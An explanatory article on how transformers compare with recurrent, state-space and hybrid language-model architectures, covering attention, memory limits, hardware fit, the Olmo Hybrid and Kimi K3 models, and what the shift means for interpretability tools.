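# Transformer dominance and the narrowing of alignment research to one architecture

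## What is a transformer, and how do recurrent, state-space and hybrid models differ?

A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly every large language model since then has used it. A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next, and chatbots produce their answers by repeating that prediction one small piece at a time. The transformer is one possible *architecture* for such a model. An architecture specifies which operations the network applies and how information passes between them. Engineers choose the architecture, and training then sets the numerical weights inside it.

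Architecture matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because part of that field works by looking inside models. This part, called interpretability, studies what a model's internal activity represents and how it produces the output. Most interpretability research has studied transformers, but *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) points to several large models that mix transformer parts with parts of a different kind and match the performance of pure transformers more efficiently. Which alignment methods would still work on a different architecture is therefore a practical question, and the answer depends mostly on how a model stores the text it has already processed.

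### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

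Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. The stream itself does no computing. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different directions in it without interfering.

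A transformer's stack alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. An attention layer moves information from one token's stream to another's, and without it the model would have to predict the next token from the current one alone. The architectures below differ almost entirely in the layer that moves information between tokens. For example, Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, keeps the general layout of Meta's Llama transformers, including the residual stream, and replaces only the attention.

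### Softmax attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The key works like a label on the token, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query is a search term. The head's output for token t is

o_t = Σ_(i≤t) softmax(q_t·k_i/√d) v_i

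The score q_t·k_i measures how well the current query matches the key of token i, and d is the width of the vectors. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training is stable. The softmax exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scaled scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted average of the values.

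Exponentiation concentrates the weight on the keys that match best. If one key among thousands matches much better than the rest, its weight approaches one and the head returns that token's value almost unchanged. A transformer can therefore look up a single item from far back in a text without identifying in advance which item will be needed.

Attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because any later query might match them. It stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Gu and Dao (2023) observe in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all.

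### Layers with a fixed-size state

Recurrent networks, the standard choice for text before 2017, take the other side of that trade. A recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size, its state, and updates it at each token. The older designs, such as the LSTM of the 1990s, had to work through a text strictly in order even during training. State-space models are a modern kind of recurrent network with roots in control theory. Their update is linear, so the steps can be regrouped and computed for many tokens at once in training. In the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced the model Mamba-2, the update is

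h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, with output C_t h_t

The input at token t is x_t and the state is h_t. A_t controls forgetting by scaling down what the state already holds. B_t sets where in the state the new input is stored and how strongly. C_t reads the output from the state. In Mamba-2, A_t is a single number between 0 and 1. At 0.99, about 37% of a stored item is left after 100 tokens, while at 0.5, about 0.1% is left after 10.

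The subscripts on A, B and C indicate that these matrices can change from token to token. Earlier state-space models used the same three matrices for every token, so they could not treat an important word differently from filler. Gu and Dao's original Mamba computed B, C and the rate of forgetting from the current token. They motivated the change with the selective copying task, in which a model must remember a few marked tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. Mamba solves this task, while models with fixed matrices fail at it.

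A second route to the same place starts from attention. Linear attention drops the softmax, so that the weight on token i is just the product k_i·q_t. The output is then the sum of v_i(k_iᵀq_t), and the query can move outside the sum:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t

The running sum S_t is a matrix of fixed size, and the model can discard a token's key and value once they are included in it. Softmax attention doesn't allow this, because each weight depends on how the new query matches every earlier key. Linear attention and state-space models have closely related layers. Keys correspond to B_t, values to x_t and queries to C_t, and Mamba-2 amounts to linear attention with forgetting added. Dao and Gu's title refers to this equivalence, but they say it covers only certain kinds of attention, which do not include softmax attention.

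Plain linear attention has an obvious defect, which is that it only ever adds. Suppose a text gives a meeting as Monday and later moves it to Thursday, and the layer produces the same key both times. A query for the meeting day then returns Monday and Thursday blended together. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, repair this with what they call the gated delta rule:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t

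Each piece has a plain meaning:

- α_t, a number between 0 and 1, forgets. It shrinks everything in the state at once.
- (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) overwrites. It removes a share β_t of whatever the state holds under the current key, and leaves content under unrelated (perpendicular) keys alone.
- β_t v_t k_tᵀ stores the new value under the current key.
- S_t q_t reads.

In the meeting example, with a key of length one, a later query returns α(1−β) times Monday plus β times Thursday. Setting β to 1 leaves only Thursday.

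Yang and colleagues tested what the two controls contribute by hiding one fact in a long text and asking models to retrieve it. They compared three models with 1.3 billion parameters (trained weights) each. Mamba-2 has only the forgetting control, DeltaNet has only the overwriting control, and Gated DeltaNet has both. When the surrounding text was about 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet found the fact 98.8% of the time and Mamba-2 only 30.4%, because Mamba-2 had let it decay. When the text was about 4,000 tokens of real essays, Mamba-2 found the fact 56.2% of the time and DeltaNet only 18.6%, because DeltaNet could not clear the essay content from its state. Gated DeltaNet scored above 91% in both cases.

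Small choices in the update rule can also decide whether a layer can do a task at all. For example, to track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s, the state has to flip at each 1. Multiplying the state by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but never flip it, and Mamba-2 does no better than guessing on this test. Mamba-3, in which Lahoti and colleagues let the state rotate as well as shrink, scores 100%. Recurrent models differ in what they can compute, so a result about one does not automatically hold for another.

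### How much memory each one needs

A softmax attention head of width 128, a common size, caches a key and a value for each token, which makes 256 numbers per token. A gated-delta head of the same width keeps a state instead, a 128 by 128 matrix of 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. The cache and the state are the same size at 64 tokens, which is a few sentences. At one million tokens, the cache holds 256 million numbers, 15,625 times as many as the state.

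Real transformers usually do somewhat better than this. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to attention, describes methods that let several heads share keys and values or store them in compressed form. If eight heads share one set, the break-even point moves from 64 tokens to 512 and the ratio at a million tokens drops to about 1,950. These methods shrink the cache by a constant factor, so it still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

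### What a fixed state gives up

A state of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited number of items exactly. In a layer of width 128, at most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular. From the 129th item on, some keys must overlap, so a query for one item also retrieves traces of others. Yang and colleagues call these overlaps memory collisions.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves the limit for every model with a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. The task is to copy a random text. After the model has processed the text, its only information about the text is in the state, so two texts that lead to the same state get the same copy. A model with |S| possible states can therefore copy at most |S| different texts correctly. There are D^L texts of length L over a vocabulary of D tokens, so the error rate is at least 1 − |S|/D^L. To copy reliably, the state's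 size in bits would have to grow in proportion to the length of the text. The paper also shows that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length is exponential in its size with a small error, though its cache grows with the text.

The theorem alone does not show that the limit matters in practice, because states are not that small. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a thousand 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Their experiments are better evidence of a practical shortfall. The researchers gave pretrained models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. Once the list reached about 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The smallest transformer also beat the largest Mamba at plain copying, even though the large Mamba states had enough room for the text. So part of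 the shortfall comes from how the models learn to use their memory, and better designs or training might reduce that part.

In one variant of their recall tests, small recurrent models trained for the task did poorly on texts longer than their training examples when the question came after the text. They handled longer texts perfectly when the question came first, because they could pick out the answer and discard the rest. A fixed-size state works well if it is clear in advance what the model needs to store.

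That comparison used the first Mamba, and the designs have improved since. The newest numbers come from Lahoti and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens and tested recall on documents of up to about 2,000 tokens. SWDE and FDA test information extraction from semi-structured and unstructured documents, and TriviaQA tests question answering. The hybrids in the table have one attention layer for every five recurrent ones.

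| Model (accuracy, %) | SWDE | FDA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 67.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 63.5 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 64.5 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 54.6 | 58.8 | 64.5 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-3 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The pure recurrent models are close to the transformer on TriviaQA but far behind on the two extraction tests. Adding a few attention layers more than closes that gap. Bias against recurrent models is unlikely to explain the finding, since Gu and Dao, who created Mamba, co-wrote the paper. General weakness cannot explain it either, because the same Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on a set of standard language benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the transformer. However, the tests used small models and short texts, so the size of the gap in a frontier model is unknown.

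Transformers are not always better at recall, either. Lahoti and colleagues hid a fact in a text of 4,096 tokens, twice the length used in training. Their transformer never found it, while Mamba-3 found it 88% of the time in the easiest version of the test. They suspect the transformer failed because of how it encodes word order rather than because of attention itself.

### Hybrids, and what to call them

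Based on results like these, Lahoti and colleagues predict that recurrent layers will mostly appear in hybrids, models that mix them with softmax attention. Fichtl and colleagues distinguish striped hybrids, which alternate the two kinds of layer in series, from fusion hybrids, which run them side by side and combine the outputs.

A common striped layout repeats a block of three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer, each with its own feed-forward part. *Beyond Standard LLMs*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, describes it layer by layer. The recurrent layers carry forward a small, compressed summary of the text, while the attention layer can look up exact items. Only the attention layer needs a cache. For one head of width 128 at a million tokens, a block of four attention layers would store 1,024 million numbers, while the hybrid block stores 256 million plus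 49,152 for its three recurrent states. This cuts memory by almost exactly three quarters, though memory still grows with the text.

People disagree over whether a hybrid is still a transformer. Raschka regards some hybrids with the three-to-one layout as transformers with state-space components and other hybrids as state-space models with transformer components, but concedes that one could argue for a single category. Fichtl and colleagues count hybrids among the alternatives to the transformer, which they contrast with "pure-attention transformers". No fact about the models settles the question, but the choice of definition affects any claim about how dominant the transformer is, because the same hybrid can count as evidence for its survival or its decline. Here, "transformer" means a model with softmax attention in every layer, and "hybrid" means a model that mixes attention layers with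 recurrent ones.

### Four tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers work mainly with a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They usually find these in the residual stream, which recurrent and hybrid models also have. All of these architectures keep their memory of earlier text outside the stream, but in different forms. A transformer's cache has a separate entry for each token, which a researcher can inspect or replace, while a recurrent state mixes all the earlier tokens into a single matrix.

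A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement the model is processing is true. It usually reads the residual stream at a chosen layer, and it does not change the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features from a very large set. People can then try to label those features. The SAE normally takes the residual stream or the output of a feed-forward layer as input, and it changes the model's behaviour only if a researcher edits the features and feeds the result back into the model.

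A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse requests more often. They usually add it at one or more layers to the residual stream, which feeds into all later layers.

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what that activity causes. The researcher chooses which part to replace, such as the residual stream at one token or the output of a single attention head, and the rest of the network computes as usual.

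## Did the transformer win because it suits matrix-multiplication hardware?

Hardware explains a good part of why the transformer replaced the recurrent networks of the 2010s, which ran badly on the available chips. It explains less of the transformer's dominance today, because newer recurrent layers run well on the same chips, and a model that mixes them with attention has now beaten a closely matched transformer. Attention also has one advantage that does not come from the hardware, which is exact recall.

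### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term in its title for when a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main historical example is the deep neural network. By her dates, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks, a design for images. Yet deep networks became a widely accepted research direction only about three decades later.

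Hooker attributes most of that delay to the CPU, the general-purpose processor of the time. A CPU works through instructions largely one after another and exchanges data with memory over a single channel. A deep network consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which break down into many small calculations that can run at the same time. GPUs, built for graphics and video games, could run them this way. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

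In this case the lottery delayed a good idea for decades. A similar argument about the transformer would be that it may well be good, but its rivals never had an equal trial.

Hooker also argues that specialised chips make it harder to pursue research ideas that don't suit them. A new chip takes two to three years and typically $30–80 million to develop, and it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chip designers therefore optimise for models that already sell. Her example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses in image recognition. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs, but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. She doesn't claim that capsule networks would otherwise have won, and she concedes that the evidence is limited because it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

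### Why matrix multiplication is cheap

Modern AI chips contain units that only multiply small matrices. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that NVIDIA's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix multiplication and 19.5 trillion in other, 32-bit arithmetic, so an operation outside matrix multiplication takes 16 times as long. The ratio has since grown to about 31 for Rubin, NVIDIA's current data-centre GPU, for which the company lists 4,000 trillion and 130 trillion.

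Suppose that nine tenths of a model's operations are matrix multiplication and one tenth are not. If each fast operation takes one unit of time, the average time per operation on an A100 is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5

The computation takes 2.5 times as long as it would if everything were matrix multiplication, and the slow tenth accounts for 64% of the time. At Rubin's ratio, the multiple rises to about 4.

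This assumes that the chip does one kind of work at a time. Good software overlaps different kinds of work, so the real loss is smaller. Hu (2026), in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs*, replaced several of the slower functions in large models with short polynomials that run on faster units, which sped up complete training steps by 0.3% to 8%.

The transformer fits this hardware well. Attention compares every query with every key in one large matrix product and takes weighted averages of the values in another. The feed-forward layers are also mostly matrix products. During training, the whole text is available in advance, so the chip can process all the tokens together.

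### Why older recurrent networks left the chips idle

An LSTM has to process tokens in order because each state is a nonlinear function of the previous one. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 4,096 consecutive steps, each too small to use the chip's full capacity. Training on many texts at once makes each step larger but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

State-space models escape this because their update is linear. Write two steps of a simplified update as h_1 = a_1 h_0 + b_1 and h_2 = a_2 h_1 + b_2. Substituting the first into the second gives

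h_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

The two steps have merged into one step of the same form, so the chip can merge neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. Twelve rounds are enough to combine 4,096 tokens. The original Mamba used this method, which is called a parallel scan. An LSTM cannot use it because its nonlinear function prevents two steps from merging into one of the same form.

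In *The Hyperscale Lottery*, Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues (2026) ran the state update of an 880-million-parameter Mamba model on an A100 in two ways. The chip processed 585 tokens per second strictly in order and 18,002 with a parallel scan, about 31 times as many, although the scan performs 58% more operations. Both versions compute the same function on the same chip, so the whole difference comes from how well the work fits the hardware. The test covered only this part of the model and did not include an LSTM, but an LSTM has to process tokens in order.

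### How Mamba-2 became a matrix multiplication

The parallel scan fixed the waiting, but it still left the matrix units unused. Dao and Gu removed that handicap in Mamba-2 by writing the whole recurrence as a single matrix M that turns all the inputs into all the outputs. Its entry for output token t and earlier token s is

M_ts = (A_t × … × A_(s+1)) (C_t · B_s)

Here C_t · B_s corresponds to the query-key score in attention, and the A terms apply the forgetting. Computing M in full uses only operations that suit the hardware, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, as it does in attention. Dao and Gu therefore cut the text into blocks. Within a block the chip uses the matrix form, and between blocks it passes on only the state. With blocks of 64 tokens, for instance, a text of 4,096 tokens needs a recurrence of 64 steps.

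The new algorithm ran 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's scan. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, Dao's optimised software for softmax attention, at around 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. Its advantage over the scan depends on the setting. In the A100 test by Geens and colleagues, which processed one text at a time, Mamba-2's state update was only 26% faster than the original Mamba's.

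To gain this speed, Mamba-2 applies one forgetting rate to a whole head, whereas the original Mamba can forget different parts of its state at different rates. Dao and Gu say this change slightly reduces expressive power but makes training much more efficient. They also rearranged the layer so that existing methods for splitting a transformer across several GPUs would work on it. They regarded the software ecosystem built around transformers as a major obstacle to any new architecture. Mamba-2 is good evidence for Hooker's second claim, because its designers made a rival competitive partly by making it more like the transformer.

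### What the redesign cost on small devices

Geens and colleagues argue that this process has gone further, and that designers now tailor state-space models to large data centres at the expense of phones, headsets and robots. They call this the hyperscale lottery. A data centre processes many requests at once, while a small device usually handles one at a time.

Their main example is a version of Mamba-3 called MIMO. When a data-centre chip generates text for many users, it spends much of its time moving states in and out of memory while its arithmetic units are idle. MIMO does more arithmetic on each state it loads, which adds little time in this case. But when a small device processes a prompt, arithmetic limits its speed, so the extra operations slow it down. For a model of the same size, the state update takes twice as many operations per token as in Mamba-2.

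Geens and colleagues estimated that, on a hypothetical small chip, a model with 880 million parameters would run at 495 tokens per second with Mamba-3, down from 602 with Mamba-2. Each token would take 22% longer and use 28% more energy. For a model with 15 million parameters, they estimated that each token would take 48% longer, because the state update makes up a larger share of the work.

These results come from models of a chip, not measurements, and the two delay figures come from different methods. The simpler method, which produced the 48%, gives a delay of only about 13% for the larger model. Speed on the simulated chip also did not decline steadily from one version to the next, since Mamba-2 was slightly faster than the original Mamba, at 602 tokens per second against 549. The loss comes from one change in Mamba-3, which also has a simpler variant without that change.

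### Chips that change to fit attention

Attention does not fit the hardware perfectly either. The softmax needs an exponential for every score, and the matrix units cannot compute exponentials. According to *FlashAttention-4*, a post on Dao's website, matrix throughput rose from 1,000 trillion to 2,250 trillion operations per second between NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, while the number of units for exponentials stayed the same. As a result, exponentials are the main bottleneck when a B200 computes attention's output. The post describes software that calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on other units and reaches 71% of the chip's peak speed.

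NVIDIA has since changed the hardware as well. It says that the matrix units had to sit idle during the softmax, and that Blackwell Ultra, the next version of the chip, doubled the throughput of the units that compute exponentials. According to NVIDIA figures cited by Hu, Rubin computes exponentials at twice the original Blackwell's rate in 32-bit arithmetic and four times its rate in 16-bit. This is the feedback Hooker described, in which a dominant design attracts hardware improvements that help keep it dominant.

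So far the effect on rival architectures looks limited. Rubin also doubles the throughput of the matrix units per clock cycle, which helps any architecture made of matrix products, including Mamba-2, and these chips remain programmable. A chip that could run only transformers would be a much stronger barrier, since it could not run the recurrent layers of a hybrid at all. It would also be a risky product, because on Hooker's figures for development time, its maker would have to bet two to three years ahead that models will keep softmax attention in every layer, while several developers are moving to hybrids.

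### Olmo Hybrid, a near-copy with a different architecture

Most comparisons between architectures are hard to interpret because the models also differ in their data and training. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI, comes close to removing these differences. It starts from the institute's transformer Olmo 3 7B and replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers used sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens.

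The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters, and each trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In early tests, the hybrid trained at least as fast as the transformer on the same hardware. The models are not perfectly matched, because their later training stages differ in some of their data and settings.

Before the main run, the researchers trained smaller models of several designs on the same data. The table shows their average prediction error on maths, code and question-answering tests, in bits per byte of text (lower is better).

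| Design | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet (3:1) | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 (3:1) | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.750 | 0.718 |

*Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a post in Interconnects, a newsletter by a member of the Olmo team, ranks the five designs in the same order as the table and says the gaps persisted as the models grew. That is true of the top two places but less so of the lower ones. The transformer beats the Mamba-2 hybrid only at 1 billion parameters and loses to it at all six smaller sizes. The designs' actual parameter counts also differ somewhat, so small gaps mean little.

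Most surprisingly, Gated DeltaNet without any attention beat the transformer at every size. This should not happen if the transformer became dominant purely because of its quality. But the result does not show that a design unsuited to matrix multiplication would do better still, because Gated DeltaNet also trains efficiently on the same chips.

### How large is the gain?

Interconnects describes the full-size hybrid as about twice as efficient to train as Olmo 3, which matches one of two measures in the paper by Merrill and colleagues. They found that the hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, making it 1.96 times as efficient. It needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same prediction error as Olmo 3 on ordinary web text, making it about 1.5 times as efficient.

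They also used the smaller models to project how the saving changes with size. A hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The 70-billion figure is extrapolated from models of at most about 1 billion parameters, and the uncertainty is wide. For one large training budget, the 95% interval for the difference in error runs from a clear hybrid advantage to a small transformer advantage. The 7-billion-parameter run is better evidence because it is an actual result at a useful size.

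The hybrid was also better on long texts. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both models were extended to handle longer texts by the same method. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored higher, with 95.8 to the hybrid's 92.8.

### What the recurrent layers add

Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the layers can compute rather than on speed. Recurrent layers can solve some problems that attention cannot, notably *state tracking*, which means following a situation through a long series of changes. In the shell game, for example, a ball lies under one of five cups, someone swaps the cups many times, and the player has to say where the ball is. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer cannot solve this in one pass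 for arbitrarily many swaps, because it has a fixed number of layers. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

A Gated DeltaNet layer can carry out each swap as it reads the instruction, if its update can reverse the sign of stored content as well as erase it. For the key k = (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the state by I − kkᵀ replaces two stored values with their average, which erases the difference between them. Multiplying it by I − 2kkᵀ exchanges them. Olmo Hybrid uses this second form, in which the overwriting strength can reach 2 instead of 1.

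The researchers tested the theory on small models with short pieces of code. In the state-tracking test, the code repeatedly swapped the values of five variables, and the model had to predict the final value of one of them. The recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the code got longer. In the recall test, the model had to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer and the hybrid were close to perfect, but the recurrent model was right only 68% of the time on a list of 128 entries, where guessing would give 50%. A third test combined the two, so the model first had to work out which entry to look up. Only the hybrid stayed accurate as the task grew.

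This difference in ability is real, but it probably doesn't explain the training gain. Hybrids without the sign-reversing update did much worse at state tracking, with 36% accuracy after 128 swaps. They did just as well in the language tests, scoring 0.667 bits per byte at 1 billion parameters, compared with 0.669 for the others. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may conflict with their theory and that some other property of Gated DeltaNet may explain the gain.

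### Post-training and immature software

The hybrid's advantage became less clear in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team applied much of Olmo 3's recipe to the hybrid. After the last step, the hybrid scored 73.6 on MMLU and the transformer 69.1. But on problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the hybrid scored 10.1 and the transformer 23.5. It was also 12 points worse than the transformer on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

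The researchers suspect that the training recipe is the cause. Much of the training data consists of answers from other, stronger models, and they think a model with a different architecture may need different teachers. That is plausible, but they have not yet shown that new data would close the gap, so the architecture itself may still be weaker at long reasoning. They also did not test whether changing the architecture affected the results of safety evaluations.

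Software caused a second problem. The hybrid scored poorly in vLLM, the standard open-source program for running the models, until the team switched off an optimisation that compiles the model into faster code. Switching it off slowed the model down. Merrill and colleagues think compilation introduces tiny numerical differences, which build up as a recurrent layer repeatedly updates its state.

This matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many long answers and learns from those that succeed. According to Interconnects, the slowdown makes the hybrid take more compute to train this way than the dense model, Olmo 3 7B. But Merrill and colleagues estimate that, for answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the transformer would need 73,800 GPU-hours and the hybrid 58,900 in its slow, safe mode. The hybrid's run would take longer, but it would use 64 GPUs instead of 96 because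 its memory of the text is smaller. In the fast mode, it would need only 44,200 GPU-hours.

On these numbers, immature software halved the hybrid's saving but did not eliminate it. However, Olmo 3 7B lacks a common technique that shrinks the cache by sharing keys and values between attention heads. A transformer with that technique would need fewer GPUs and might well be cheaper than the hybrid in its slow mode.

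When the model was released, Interconnects predicted that proper support for such models would take another three to six months. Hooker's definition of the hardware lottery includes software, which looks like the larger obstacle here. The hybrid trained on ordinary GPUs without losing speed, but then had problems with tools and recipes developed on transformers.

### What hardware fit leaves unexplained

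Other designs also suited these chips. Dao and Gu describe convolutional networks as hardware-friendly, and linear attention has had a form that trains in parallel since 2020. Neither replaced softmax attention in large language models. In 2023 Dao wrote that researchers had proposed many approximations of attention that need less compute, but as far as he knew, most large training runs still used the standard version. If suiting the hardware were enough to win, at least one of these alternatives should have done better.

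Their weakness at exact recall is the best explanation for why they did not. Jelassi and colleagues proved a limit for models with a fixed-size state that holds on any chip, and recall tests on small Olmo models show the same weakness in practice. Merrill and colleagues also cite earlier research that attributes most of the gap in prediction error between linear recurrent networks and transformers to recall from the preceding text.

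The history of FlashAttention supports both sides. Dao reports that the first version reached only 25–40% of an A100's theoretical maximum speed and that the second reached 50–73%. Attention was valuable enough for people to spend years adapting it to chips it did not fit perfectly. But rival designs received less work, and nobody knows how they would have performed with the same amount.

The need for recall justifies some attention layers, but not necessarily attention in every layer. When Merrill and colleagues varied the share of attention layers in models with 1 billion parameters, error was lowest, at 0.669, with attention in a quarter of the layers, compared with 0.674 for half and 0.682 for the full transformer. Developers kept attention in every layer for so long partly because good alternatives arrived late. Gated DeltaNet, for example, appeared only in 2024. According to Interconnects,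 the first wave of alternatives, around December 2023, faded partly because they were difficult to implement and the tools were poor, but also because they performed less well when developers scaled them up.

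## How dominant is the transformer in late 2026?

Almost every large language model with a public design still uses softmax attention, but some now also pass information between tokens in other ways. In one large catalogue of open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download), about a quarter are hybrids, which also have recurrent layers. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was a hybrid. Several other developers have kept attention in every layer and made it more efficient. Nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google knows in detail what their best models use.

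### A count of open-weight models

Sebastian Raschka maintains a gallery of language-model architectures, with one card per model, and tallies their mechanisms on a page called *Attention Mechanism Distribution*. On 2 December 2026 the tally covered 138 cards. Of these, 23 list DeltaNet, Lightning Attention or Kimi Delta Attention, which are all forms of linear attention. Another nine list Mamba or mLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. No card is in both groups, so 32 of the 138 models (23%) have recurrent layers. Only one of them, xLSTM 7B, has no attention, and the other 31 are hybrids.

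The table combines Raschka's lists into broader groups. A model can belong to more than one of the first three.

| Layers listed on the card | Cards | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent layers | 32 | 23% |
| Sliding-window or other local attention | 46 | 33% |
| Sparse attention, which selects the tokens it reads | 22 | 16% |
| None of these | 48 | 35% |

The 106 cards without recurrent layers make up 77% of the gallery, so the transformer is still the usual choice. But at most about a third of the models apply attention to the whole text in every layer, as the original transformer did.

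These shares come from a curated gallery and don't measure how much people use each design or how much compute goes into it. Olmicro, a hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters, counts as much as Kimi K3, which has about a thousand times as many. As Raschka notes, the table also counts cards rather than model families, and four series (Qwen, Nemotron, Ling and Kimi) supply 19 of the 32 recurrent cards. Some hybrids are missing, including Olmo Hybrid. The gallery also includes models as old as GPT-2, so the share of hybrids among new releases is probably higher than 23%.

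### Kimi K3

The most important hybrid so far is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released as an open-weight model in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, because most of the feed-forward part consists of 896 "experts" and the model selects 16 at a time.

Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use softmax attention. Kimi Delta Attention is a recurrent method that refines Gated DeltaNet by replacing its single forgetting rate with a separate rate for each dimension of the key. According to the configuration reported by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the model repeats a block of three recurrent layers and one softmax layer 23 times, then adds a final softmax layer. The softmax layers store their keys and values in compressed form. Only these 24 layers need a growing cache, so the cache takes up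 26% of the memory that 93 such layers would need.

Moonshot had first tried the design in a model with 48 billion parameters. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented the design as a drop-in replacement for full attention. Kimi K3 came out nine months later and is 58 times as large as that first model.

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) gives an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency (roughly, how much a model improves for a given amount of compute) over Kimi K2, Moonshot's previous large model. That figure combines the effect of adding recurrent layers, which Kimi K2 lacked, with the effects of a new way for layers to draw on earlier layers (Attention Residuals), a sparser choice of experts, and better training methods and data. The matched comparison between Olmo Hybrid and its transformer twin, which found a saving of 1.5 to 2 times in training tokens, is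 better evidence about the recurrent layers, though the models were far smaller.

Kimi K3 shows that a hybrid can handle long texts well at this scale. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, it scored 74.7 in the model card's comparison, while GPT-5.5 scored 74.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.7 and Claude Fable 5 70.0. The top three scores are close, but a serious weakness in recall should have put Kimi K3 well behind. The technical report ranks it below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, the strongest closed models at the time.

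### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available in October 2026, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Progress Index, a common scale from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

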